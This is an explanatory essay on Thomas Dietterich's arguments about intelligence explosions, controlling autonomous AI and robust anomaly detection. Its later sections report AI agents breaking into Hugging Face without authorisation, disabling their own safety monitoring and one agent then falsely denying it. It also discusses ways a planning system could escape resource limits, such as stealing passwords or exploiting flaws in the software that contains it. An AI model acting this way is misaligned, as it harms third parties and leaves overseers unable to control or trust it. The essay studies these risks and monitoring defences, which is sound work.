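Dietterich was more worried about crime than about a runaway intelligence explosion. His examples were malware that mutates and bots that spread false information to move stock prices. But he also told GiveWell, eight months before the San Juan conference, that AAAI's 2008–09 panel had produced few concrete results, that the long-term questions needed much more investigation, and that research grants would probably draw academics to safety.

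### Four steps to a runaway

Dietterich left out the memory argument when he next wrote on the subject. The online magazine Edge had asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. It suggests, he wrote, that researchers are piling up a kind of "Smartonium" that will go off by itself once there is enough of it in one place. He argued that an intelligence explosion could not happen by accident. Somebody would have to build a system that carries out four steps and repeats them:

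1. The system experiments on the world. Reasoning alone can extend mathematics and parts of physics, but most sciences advance by collecting evidence, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider.
2. The experiments reveal new simplifying structures, meaning regularities that let a computer solve a problem without searching through every possibility.
3. The system uses those structures to design new computing devices and algorithms.
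4. It grants these designs autonomy and resources, so that they can run the same cycle and produce still more powerful "offspring".

Dietterich thought the first and third steps were clearly feasible in 2015, pointing to existing "automated scientists" and to programs that had designed algorithms. He knew of no system that had done the fourth.

Most of the technical argument is in the second step. Nearly all interesting problems of inference, such as finding the best strategy in a game or working out the structure of a molecule, are NP-hard. They belong to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Dietterich wrote that, on the current understanding, the computation needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more part in the same time. A machine that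 built a successor twice as fast as itself would therefore gain very little unless it also found a shortcut, and the successor would soon need another shortcut.

In a simple model, the first redesign improves a system by one unit, and each later redesign brings *r* times the improvement of the one before. If *r* is one half, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and they never add up to more than 2. If *r* is 1 or greater, the total grows without limit. Shortcuts are hard to find, which is a reason to expect *r* to be below 1.

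The same model shows where Dietterich took his case against the nuclear metaphor too far. In Communications of the ACM's video *Rise of Concerns about AI*, released that autumn, he said there was "no reason to expect" a threshold. He is right that a heap of AI programs does not ignite by itself, but the model has a threshold, at *r* = 1, in how much each generation helps to build the next. Good described that process in 1965, and it does not require Smartonium.

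The argument from NP-hardness is also limited. The term describes the worst cases of a problem, and programs routinely solve large practical cases that are easier. Human scientists don't solve NP-hard problems exactly either, but rely on approximations and good guesses, and a machine that was better at both could do the same.

Dietterich considered the first three steps safe because they yield knowledge and designs, which people can study before using them. He called the fourth dangerous. Almost all the offspring would fail, as most new software does at first, but with enough reproduction and variation "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He therefore disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky less than the press coverage suggested. He accepted that a runaway could happen but thought people could prevent it fairly easily.

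Dietterich considered where to intervene. He thought it unwise to hope that the second step would fail, since few engineers believe their research has reached its limits. Governments might regulate the third step, as some people had proposed for synthetic biology, but enforcement would be hard. He therefore focused on the fourth step, where he wanted strict limits on the resources that an automated designer may give its designs. He recognized the objection that a "devious" system could persuade people to give it more. He replied that such scenarios make great science fiction, but "in practice it is easy to limit the resources", and engineers do so every day when they test new devices.

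This reply is weak because the devices on an engineer's test bench do not plan. A circuit stays within its current limit because it cannot look for another power source. Dietterich had answered the objection that a system that plans might persuade someone to help it, but he did not address the possibility that it might steal a password or find a flaw in the software that contains it. By MIRI's standard, a limit that such a system could get around is not a safeguard. He showed that a limit is easy to set, which few people would dispute, but he offered no evidence on whether it is easy to enforce against a capable adversary, which was an open question in 2015.

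### Superintelligence as a badly instructed machine

Three weeks after the San Juan conference, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) made a different argument in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog of a computing research body. They were responding to the "luminaries" who had been warning about the future of humanity. They named three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the tale of a boy who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science fact.

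Nearly the same phrase appears in a press statement from Dietterich's university that March, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015). The statement applies it to machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people, though that wording is the press office's. Dietterich himself said, "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". In the same statement, he welcomed Musk's $10 million and said that the risks of AI were getting "long-overdue attention". The remark about self-awareness misses the long-term argument, much as LeCun's later remark about survival instincts did.

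Dietterich and Horvitz published the full version of their joint argument, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015. It dropped the line about science fiction and extended the list to five classes of risk.

| Class of risk | Example | Response they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A vehicle or home robot receives a surprising input | Testing as careful as for autopilots, and a monitor that compares behaviour with the designers' intentions |
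| Cyberattacks | An attacker alters a system's training data or its built-in preferences | No control over high-stakes decisions until the system can survive a large attack |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice | A passenger asks for the fastest route to the airport and the car drives at 125 mph | Systems that work out what people mean, and stop to "ask for directions" |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from the autopilot without understanding the situation | Systems that foresee when a person must take control and supply the critical information |
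| Socioeconomic effects | Automation helps to hold wages below the growth in output | Economic policies that share the gains broadly |

In January they put all fears of out-of-control superintelligence in the third class. By October they wrote more cautiously that "many of the dystopian scenarios" were variations on the theme. They saw each as a failure by people to tell the system correctly how to behave. They called this an old problem, since any AI system that deals with people has to reason about what they intend instead of obeying literally.

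The comparison is partly fair, since the car and the paper-clip machine both do exactly what somebody asked. But a passenger can press the brake, and in Bostrom's story nobody can stop the machine. Dietterich and Horvitz recast the first step of the loss-of-control argument as an engineering problem but did not address why a machine might resist correction. Their remedy, a system that is always open to feedback, assumes that the machine will let people correct it, and long-term researchers regard ensuring this as the hard part. A system could also understand what people want without acting on it, as a con artist does with a victim.

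They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had done in-depth formal work on the possibility, and allowed that a system redesigning itself might make "significant jumps in competencies". That concession matters because one or two large jumps might be enough to produce a system that plans better than its overseers.

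They also conceded that computer scientists must continue to study the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future". They called for deeper study of whether superintelligence could lead to "even temporary losses of control", and for safety practices if the danger proved significant. They also described the danger of an autonomous program that has access to weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules, but no careful human oversight. Such a program, they noted, "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to be dangerous. Microsoft's own account of the article, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, added fear to the list of risks.

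Dietterich and Horvitz clearly put the near-term problems ahead of the long-term research. They introduced the near-term problems with the words "More importantly" and wanted researchers to concentrate on them intensively. They supported the long-term research with much the same insurance argument as the open letter's priorities document.

### How readers on LessWrong took it

The January post reached the long-term AI safety community within days, partly through the BBC. A writer on LessWrong described it as an attempt to play down existential risk. The writer objected that AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had "lost the plot", so self-monitoring and a sense of what is reasonable were far beyond the state of the art. The writer also complained that Dietterich and Horvitz had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a qualitatively harder problem.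 The writer suspected that the two did not really believe in superintelligence and instead expected an endless series of slightly better Siris.

That guess was wrong about both of them. Horvitz had raised the question of superintelligence himself in 2014, and Dietterich had accepted in his essay for Edge that an intelligence explosion was possible.

Other readers objected to how the writer had quoted the post. The user jsteinhardt pointed out that the excerpt stopped mid-paragraph, just before the authors said how much work remained on the risks. He asked for a correction and a new title. The writer added the missing paragraphs, and the writer's post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*. Another commenter noted that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third names on FLI's open letter, and took them to be telling the public to stay calm and fund more safety research. The reply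 was that the field did not have the problem under control, and that nobody in mainstream academia was working on how to control a superintelligence. A reader then mentioned that Nate Soares of MIRI had just presented one of MIRI's open problems at an AAAI workshop that Dietterich attended.

The two groups were in the same room that January, and members of one were arguing over whether the other had understood them. In the most useful comment in the thread, a reader wrote that superintelligence is much less dangerous if it arrives slowly, and that the claim that it will arrive rapidly is the most questionable part of the case. Dietterich's four steps addressed that claim.

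The complaint about common sense is much weaker now because language models are good at guessing what people mean by a loosely worded request. The complaint about control still stands, and Dietterich and Horvitz did not answer it, although they had nine months between the post and the article.

### Open letters and a survey he would not answer

Dietterich did not at first move closer to the long-term side in response to large language models. In July 2023, AIhub (2023), a website where AI researchers discuss their field, published a conversation about two recent appeals, FLI's call for a pause in AI development and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. Dietterich called talk of existential threats "a distraction and a diversion" from nearer ones. He thought it very hard to say whether AI, climate change or synthetic biology was most likely to destroy humanity,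 and added that every species goes extinct with probability one, so the only question is when.

The new threats he had in mind were deepfakes and fraud. A woman he knew had spent about an hour believing that kidnappers held her daughter, because she could talk to a synthetic copy of the daughter. He said he was "stunned" that he had not thought of the problem before it happened. This admission weakens his position a little. If one of the field's most experienced people failed to foresee convincing fakes, his sense that the larger danger was remote deserves less confidence, and so do the forecasts of those who disagree with him.

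He then turned to motives. He said both appeals came from organisations that depend on donations from people worried about existential threats, and were "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". One of the organisations, FLI, had used such donations to pay for his own research eight years earlier. He repeated the critics' suspicion that companies such as OpenAI wanted rules that would keep competitors out, but added that he did not know the people involved. He put Bengio and his fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in a third group, which seemed to him sincerely concerned and possibly exploited by the others.

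Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the best reply to the suspicion about companies. He points out that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This does not address what Dietterich said about charities and their donors. But a charity that needs money can still be right about the danger, and once Dietterich had granted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere, he should have answered their arguments without appealing to anyone's funding.

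Dietterich was just as unhappy with opinion polls. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey about the future of AI, including the probability of human extinction. Dietterich read the questions and declined. Early in 2024 he told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that a machine would one day outperform people at every possible task. He said that not every researcher accepts this assumption, and that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but his main objection was that respondents were guessing. He thought the subject needed funding for a careful analysis of each risk and benefit instead.

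Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it because the questions included no mechanism for extinction.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is only half convincing. Asking "if such a machine existed, what would follow?" does not claim that it will exist, although headline writers tend to drop the "if". His demand for a mechanism is stronger, and he gave a good example of one in his 2015 essay, where he set out what would have to happen and in what order. However, if sceptics refuse, as he did, to fill in the questionnaire because they dislike its wording, the results will make the field look more worried than it is.

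### The four steps in 2026

The steps are specific enough to check against what AI systems now do.

Experiment, the first step, still limits progress in most of science. Recent successes in mathematics do not change that, because Dietterich exempted mathematics from the start. But his example of the Large Hadron Collider is a poor guide to AI research, where experiments on new training methods run on computers. A system therefore needs a lot of computing time to improve AI but very little contact with the physical world, so the need for experiments would limit a runaway intelligence explosion less than he suggested.

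The second step has changed most. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It stated that every method needs, in the worst case, at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. Dietterich's claim about exponential running time depended on an assumption of this kind. The better-known conjecture that P differs from NP remains open, but it is too weak to support his claim. It implies only that no method solves an NP-hard problem in time bounded by a fixed power of *n*, and many growth rates lie between a fixed power and an exponential.

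A faster machine can help much more if the running time falls inside that range. For example, a computer that can perform 2⁶⁰ steps, about a billion billion, can handle 60 variables if the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, and doubling the computer's speed adds one more. If the algorithm takes 2^√n steps, the computer can handle 3,600 variables, and doubling its speed adds 121. Real algorithms carry overheads that may wipe out such gains for problems of practical size, and a better method for 3-SAT does not by itself train a better model.

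Dietterich wrote in 2015 that there would be no explosion unless systems could repeatedly discover new structures, or "unless our current understanding of computational complexity is incorrect". In October 2026 that understanding turned out to be incorrect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Dietterich's argument now depends partly on whether systems can make such discoveries repeatedly. A runaway would still need a long run of them in the problems that matter for building AI, but exponential running time is no longer a settled reason why that run must end.

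The third step is no longer much of an obstacle. Dietterich wrote in 2015 that almost no AI systems were designing algorithms or computing devices, which he found reassuring. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so people are using AI systems to build AI systems. He once suggested that regulators might want to restrict such work, but doing so would now mean restricting the ordinary business of every large AI company.

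That leaves his fourth step and the claim that people can easily control it. As late as August 2025 he doubted that there was much autonomy to control. In a conversation published by AIhub (2025), he said that virtually all the "agentic systems" on sale were ordinary programs with no more autonomy than other software. They chained several calls to a language model because a single call gave muddled results when there was too much to keep track of. He did worry about what would happen when two such systems interacted and exploited each other's rewards, and said that "people are just not prepared". He also thought that proving a system correct was almost hopeless unless each component was narrow enough to reason about. Stuart Russell had asked in a book what happens if researchers succeed in building a machine with broad abilities, and Dietterich wanted to know how anyone would test such a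 machine.

The question became practical a year later, in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that an intruder had been stealing data from its systems over several days. The company alerted the FBI. PolitiFact explained in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) that the intruders were AI agents from OpenAI acting without human direction. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) on two further cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

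These incidents count directly against the claim that limiting a system's resources is easy. Agents broke in and took data that nobody had granted them, without having to persuade anyone. Some experts blamed OpenAI for setting up its test environment badly, which would mean that ordinary good engineering, of the kind Dietterich relies on, could have prevented the theft. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that July, rejected the related excuse that the AI was only doing what it was told. It granted that this was true in a sense, since presumably nobody had told the model not to hack another company, but still concluded that a misaligned AI had gone rogue. Dietterich and Horvitz's comparison to the Sorcerer's Apprentice fits the case well, but it left out the possibility that the AI would break into someone else's systems.

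None of this is the fourth step, because the agents did not design more capable successors and supply them with computing power. People at the laboratories still decide which models to train and how much to spend on them. But Dietterich's safeguard depends on those people choosing restraint. Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers see the companies racing towards more autonomous systems while safety falls behind.

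Dietterich has since put his name to that accusation too. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could "escape human control, yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and the contact addresses belong to the Center. Three years earlier, Dietterich had likened the Center's sentence about extinction to a fundraising letter. His signature doesn't prove that he now shares the Center's fears, because the statement attributes the warning to Anthropic, and its signatories include both the president of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. The signature is consistent with his 2015 argument that an intelligence explosion happens only if somebody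 sets out to build one.

The clearest evidence of a change came eight days later, when AIhub (2026) published a conversation about "rogue AI". Dietterich compared the agents with old computer viruses that still circulate on machines nobody has retired. He said AI systems could well build similar programs that persist forever, and "in that sense, we will lose control of those things". He was unsure whether to call them rogue, but said "uncontrolled, unstoppable, it is".

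He still saw a way to intervene. If an agent has to call a language model on somebody else's computers, the owner can stop it by cutting off its access. But the owner must first know which agent is calling, and agents today carry only API keys, which are passwords that any program can present. Dietterich wanted every agent to have a cryptographic identity, though this would not help stop an agent running on a model that anyone can download. Intervening had been "easy" in 2015 but now came with "a lot of problems that need to be solved".

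So he has revised his view of how hard control is. He did not mention extinction or an intelligence explosion in the conversation, and he explained what went wrong as a safety engineer would, saying that OpenAI had monitored its agents poorly and was not properly organised to run them. He said that people who work on safety-critical systems have known for decades that "there is no such thing as automation", because every automated system needs a human organisation around it to find its failures before they cause serious trouble. Waymo had to hire human monitors for its self-driving cars, and programmers who use AI now spend their time checking what it writes. He called the hope of fully autonomous agents a "pipe dream", and expected that ordinary consumers would not want the burden of supervising them.

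## Dietterich's research on situations a system was not trained for

Dietterich's technical research complements his belief that people must watch over automated systems. He described this work in his presidential address to AAAI in Phoenix in February 2016. The printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), lists five things that AI systems in cars, operating theatres, stock exchanges, power grids and weapons must withstand: mistakes by human operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in the system's model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out.

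Long-term researchers start from the problem of badly specified goals. Dietterich called this a particularly serious form of human error but then set it aside. He was most interested in the last item on his list, situations a system was not trained for, because it would remain even if engineers dealt with all the others.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

When it is uncertain which disease a patient has, a medical program can assign a probability to each disease on a list. The diseases on the list are known unknowns. The program cannot reason about a disease missing from the list, which is an unknown unknown.

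Dietterich gave two reasons why engineers cannot complete the list. First, nobody can write down every condition that must hold for a car to start, since the list would have to include the absence of a potato in the tail pipe. Second, a complete model would be too complex to learn. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rate grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of data.

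He also criticised the habit of treating every AI problem as one of optimisation. That approach "assumes that the optimization objective is correct", and the best solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. The same criticism applies to Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Dietterich drew his lesson from biology, where organisms survive through diversity and redundancy, without an exact model of their surroundings.

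He then listed eight ideas. The first four deal with known unknowns and the rest with unknown unknowns.

1. **Robust optimisation.** Choose the plan that works best when an imaginary adversary alters the numbers in the problem. Give the adversary a limited budget, because an unlimited one makes every plan uselessly cautious.
2. **Regularisation.** Penalise complicated models during training so that they do not memorise their examples. For one common type of classifier, this is mathematically the same as training against an adversary who can shift the examples slightly.
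3. **Risk-sensitive objectives.** Maximise the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth, and accept fewer very good ones. In Dietterich's illustration this raised the average of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94.
4. **Robust inference.** Reason with whole sets of probability distributions, or choose the medical test most likely to produce a diagnosis that further tests would not overturn.
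5. **Detecting model failures.** Find out that the model does not fit the situation before acting on it.
6. **Causal models.** Learn what causes what, since causes carry over to new situations better than correlations do.
7. **Portfolios.** Keep several methods, so that another can succeed where one fails. SATzilla, a program that picks among solvers for logic problems, solved 92% of a test set within 20 minutes per problem, while the best single solver shown managed 80%.
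8. **Expanding the model.** Add knowledge, and keep testing, because every addition can introduce an error.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Dietterich (2017), adds practical ways to carry out the fifth idea. An agent's estimate of its prospects should rise as it nears its goal, so a sudden drop suggests that the world has changed. ALVINN, a self-steering vehicle of the early 1990s, used the same internal features to steer and to reconstruct its camera image, so a poor reconstruction could indicate that the road was unfamiliar.

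### Why a classifier forces new objects into old classes

FLI gave Dietterich $200,000 for a project centered on the fifth idea. He had met the problem in his own laboratory, where his group had trained a vision system to identify insects from freshwater streams. Scientists count these insects to judge the health of the water. The system was trained to recognize 54 groups of insects and did well on test images, but a net dragged through a real stream also collects leaves, twigs and species outside those groups.

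Standard training teaches a classifier only to tell the known classes apart. In effect, it divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so a picture of a twig has to fall into one of them. The classifier's probabilities for the 54 classes add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

Dietterich and his colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to reject any image for which the highest probability is low. At best, the system still rejected over 20% of the known insects as new and accepted over 20% of the new objects as known insects.

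Their first experiments under the grant tested a more principled remedy, conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. If the set is empty, the system abstains. The guarantee holds only if new data resemble the training data, and the team wanted to know what happens when they don't.

Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, FLI's page on the project, that the method worked very well on familiar classes but failed on new ones. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, adding more examples of the known classes, the standard remedy for a weak classifier, made the failure worse. The forest became very confident that the new objects belonged to old classes. The team saw a similar effect when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small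 photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it characters from the computer game Nethack.

The alternative was to put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how unusual each input is, and the system refuses to classify any input that scores above a threshold. A car might then slow down and pull over, or a robot might ask a person for help. The team compared eight detectors and found that Isolation Forest worked best. It repeatedly divides the data at random, and unusual points end up alone after only a few divisions. Even so, when Dietterich trained it on the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet, it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters.

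Dietterich was already working on this subject before the grant. He had published on automated insect identification in 2010 and on comparing anomaly detectors in 2013, before FLI existed. In the project's first year, his team rebuilt that comparison, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft. The next result answered a safety question that the earlier work had left open by showing how to set the threshold so that the system is sure to catch most of the inputs it was not trained for, which weakens a possible objection that the project only relabelled his earlier research.

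### A guarantee of detection

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), by Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and two others, gave the first such method that works under fairly general conditions. The problem is hard because nobody has labelled examples of the unfamiliar objects, so nobody can directly count how many the detector catches.

Suppose scientists have two collections of images. One is clean and contains only known insects. The other comes straight from the stream, without labels, and a fraction *a* of its objects are unfamiliar. For any alarm threshold, let *F* be the share of familiar objects that score above it, *U* the share of unfamiliar objects above it, and *T* the share of all stream objects above it. Every stream object is either familiar or unfamiliar, so

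*T* = (1 − *a*)*F* + *aU*

The scientists can measure *T* on the stream collection and *F* on the clean one. If they also know *a*, they can solve for the quantity they cannot observe:

*U* = (*T* − (1 − *a*)*F*) / *a*

Suppose *a* = 0.10 and, at a given threshold, the detector flags 5% of the clean images and 14.4% of the stream images. Familiar objects make up 90% of the stream collection, so they account for 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 of the 14.4 percentage points. The other 9.9 points must come from unfamiliar objects, which make up 10% of the collection, so the detector catches 99% of them.

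The algorithm repeats this calculation at each possible threshold and keeps the highest one at which *U* still meets the target, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms. The guarantee still holds with a poor detector, but the threshold has to be lower, so people have to check more false alarms.

Scientists will rarely know *a* exactly. If they use a guess *g* in its place, the formula returns *F* + (*a*/*g*)(*U* − *F*). When *g* is too large, this estimate is lower than the true *U*, provided that the detector flags unfamiliar objects more often than familiar ones. In the example, a guess of 12% gives an estimate of 83% when the truth is 99%. The algorithm compensates by lowering the threshold, so it catches at least as many unfamiliar objects as guaranteed. When *g* is too small, the estimate is too high and the guarantee no longer holds.

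Overestimating the share of unfamiliar objects can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the true share is 10%, the guess is 11% and the target detection rate is 99%. Even if the detector catches every unfamiliar object, its estimated detection rate reaches 99% only when it also flags 89% of the familiar ones. With a target of 95%, it has to flag 45% of them. When Liu and colleagues tried overestimates of up to one percentage point with a 95% target, detection improved by 1 to 5 points and false alarms rose by 1 to 33.6 points.

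The calculation so far ignores sampling error. To allow for it, the authors proved how many images *n* each collection needs:

*n* > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − *a*)/*a*)²

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the accepted shortfall in detection. If 10% of objects are unfamiliar (*a* = 0.10), with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula requires almost 7.9 million images in each collection. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it requires more than 800 million. In practice the method needs far fewer. In a test on artificial data, each collection had 10,000 points, and 10% of those in the mixed collection were unfamiliar. The method caught an average of 97.5% of the unfamiliar points, against a target of 98%. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

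In an interview that FLI later added to its page, Dietterich said the method is guaranteed, "with high probability," to find 99% of new objects. The guarantee holds only if the unfamiliar objects encountered later come from the same source as those in the sample. That is a reasonable assumption for insects from the same streams, but less so for cars, which may meet a kind of vehicle that nobody had built when the sample was collected.

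### The work with Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, co-authored the guarantee and later became a prominent voice on extinction risk. He and Dietterich also worked on improving the detectors, because a better detector raises fewer false alarms at the same level of safety.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) gave a trained classifier a little more training on two kinds of images. They rewarded the right answer on its usual images, as before. On a large collection of unrelated images, they penalised any departure from equal probabilities across the classes, so that the classifier learned to make low-confidence predictions about them. The unfamiliar test images came from types of data in neither collection. The table shows the share of familiar images the system wrongly flagged when the threshold was low enough to catch 95%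 of the unfamiliar ones.

| Images the classifier knows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 200 kinds of object (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| 365 kinds of scene (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The house-number classifier even learned to flag emojis, although its extra training images were all natural photographs. Variety in those images mattered. With noise-distorted pictures instead, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at spotting anything else.

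The other paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), dealt with a different problem, familiar objects in degraded images. To create a benchmark called ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich took the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of damage, including snow, fog, motion blur and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a classifier's errors over the five levels and divided by the total for AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The classifier's score is the average over the 15 kinds, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

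ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7, but most of that gain came from its greater accuracy on clean images. When the authors measured only how much damage to an image raised the error rate, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Apart from the gains in accuracy, years of progress had hardly made classifiers more robust, and the authors concluded that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman". Much larger networks did better on both measures. A companion test used sequences of images that changed very slightly from one frame to the next. When the object only grew or shrank, a smaller ResNet changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

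An FLI grant funded this research. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined robustness as a reliability engineer would, measuring average performance across the kinds of image corruption that occur in ordinary camera use. They contrasted this with robustness to adversarial examples, which concerns worst-case performance.

### How these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Outlier exposure is still competitive. *RankOOD* (2025) compares detection methods, and outlier exposure was the only one to beat the paper's own method at spotting unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes, though it has the advantage of seeing outliers during training. Its benefit varies a great deal with the data. *AOE* (2026) reports that, for such lookalike images on a common benchmark, outlier exposure cut the false positive rate from 48.2% to 19.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 54.8% to 52.6% on a 200-class version of ImageNet.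 The improved version that the paper proposes reached about 50.5% on the ImageNet test.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the whole approach is mistaken. A classifier's uncertainty shows whether it can decide between cat and dog, but an airplane may happen to have the features that separate the two, so the classifier may confidently label it as one of them. They found that outlier exposure helped on most of their tests of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles or conditions.

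That drawback shows a conflict between Dietterich's two projects with Hendrycks. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about strange-looking images, while ImageNet-C measures how often it classifies them correctly. An engineer has to decide which kind of failure matters more. A car in fog should still recognise a pedestrian, but an insect counter can leave a blurred twig for a scientist to identify.

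In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that ImageNet-C has also become dated. Models now train on billions of web images, which already include plenty of blur, noise and compression, so a high score may show only that the model has seen such damage before. They built six stranger distortions, such as images made of other images, and compared models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, so "subhuman", a fair verdict in 2019, no longer holds for recognition of damaged images.

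### What high-reliability organisations can teach

If no detector catches everything, someone has to handle what is missed. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) turned to research on aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and electricity grids. After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology and still avoid accidents. They and their colleagues identified five attributes of these organisations, and Dietterich asked what each would require of a team that includes an AI system.

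| Attribute | What the AI system should do | What its operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Monitor itself, the team and the surroundings for anomalies, near misses and side effects | Study every near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign of poor vigilance |
| Reluctance to simplify | Combine varied models, so that an error in one does not decide the outcome | Bring in people with different training and let them challenge each other's explanations |
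| Sensitivity to operations | Share its picture of the situation, and behave in ways the team can predict | Keep a small group who always know the state of the whole system |
| Commitment to resilience | Replan with the team as events unfold, without holding to a fixed policy | Practise improvising together when something surprising happens |
| Flexible structure | Model its own expertise and each operator's, and send problems to the right person | Let anyone stop operations, and let the person who knows most decide |

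In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, slides for a workshop on decision theory and the future of AI, Dietterich graded the methods then available. For a system working alone, he gave an A for keeping track of its situation, a B for detecting anomalies (his own group's speciality), a D for explaining them and an F for improvising a solution. For people and AI working together, he gave nothing higher than a C.

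Dietterich also concluded that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check every match might handle that many false alarms, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not.

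Dietterich also proposed that the AI system monitor the people on the team. If it detects complacency, overconfidence or "hubris", he wrote, it "should be empowered to halt operations".

### Whether this would help against a system with its own aims

Dietterich doubted that the idea of a machine resisting its owners was useful, and he did not design this work for such a machine. In his view, HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was "just doing what it had been programmed to do".

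His methods could still help in two ways. First, they could help keep a system from acting on the wrong aims. A system that has learned what people want from examples may misjudge their wishes in a situation unlike any of those examples. If it detects that the situation is unfamiliar, it can stop and ask instead of acting on the mistake. Dietterich included this step in the plan he gave FLI, in which a system would first rule out unsafe outcomes and only then pursue its goal.

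The other concerns what happens afterwards. A system with harmful aims must at some point do something unusual, such as obtaining a password or copying itself to another machine. A monitor that compares its behaviour with the normal pattern might flag the first clumsy attempts, and an organisation that investigates every near miss would follow them up, whatever the system's motives. In his workshop slides, Dietterich wrote that "even very powerful AI systems" will have a human team to set their goals, decide how much autonomy they get and judge when to trust them.

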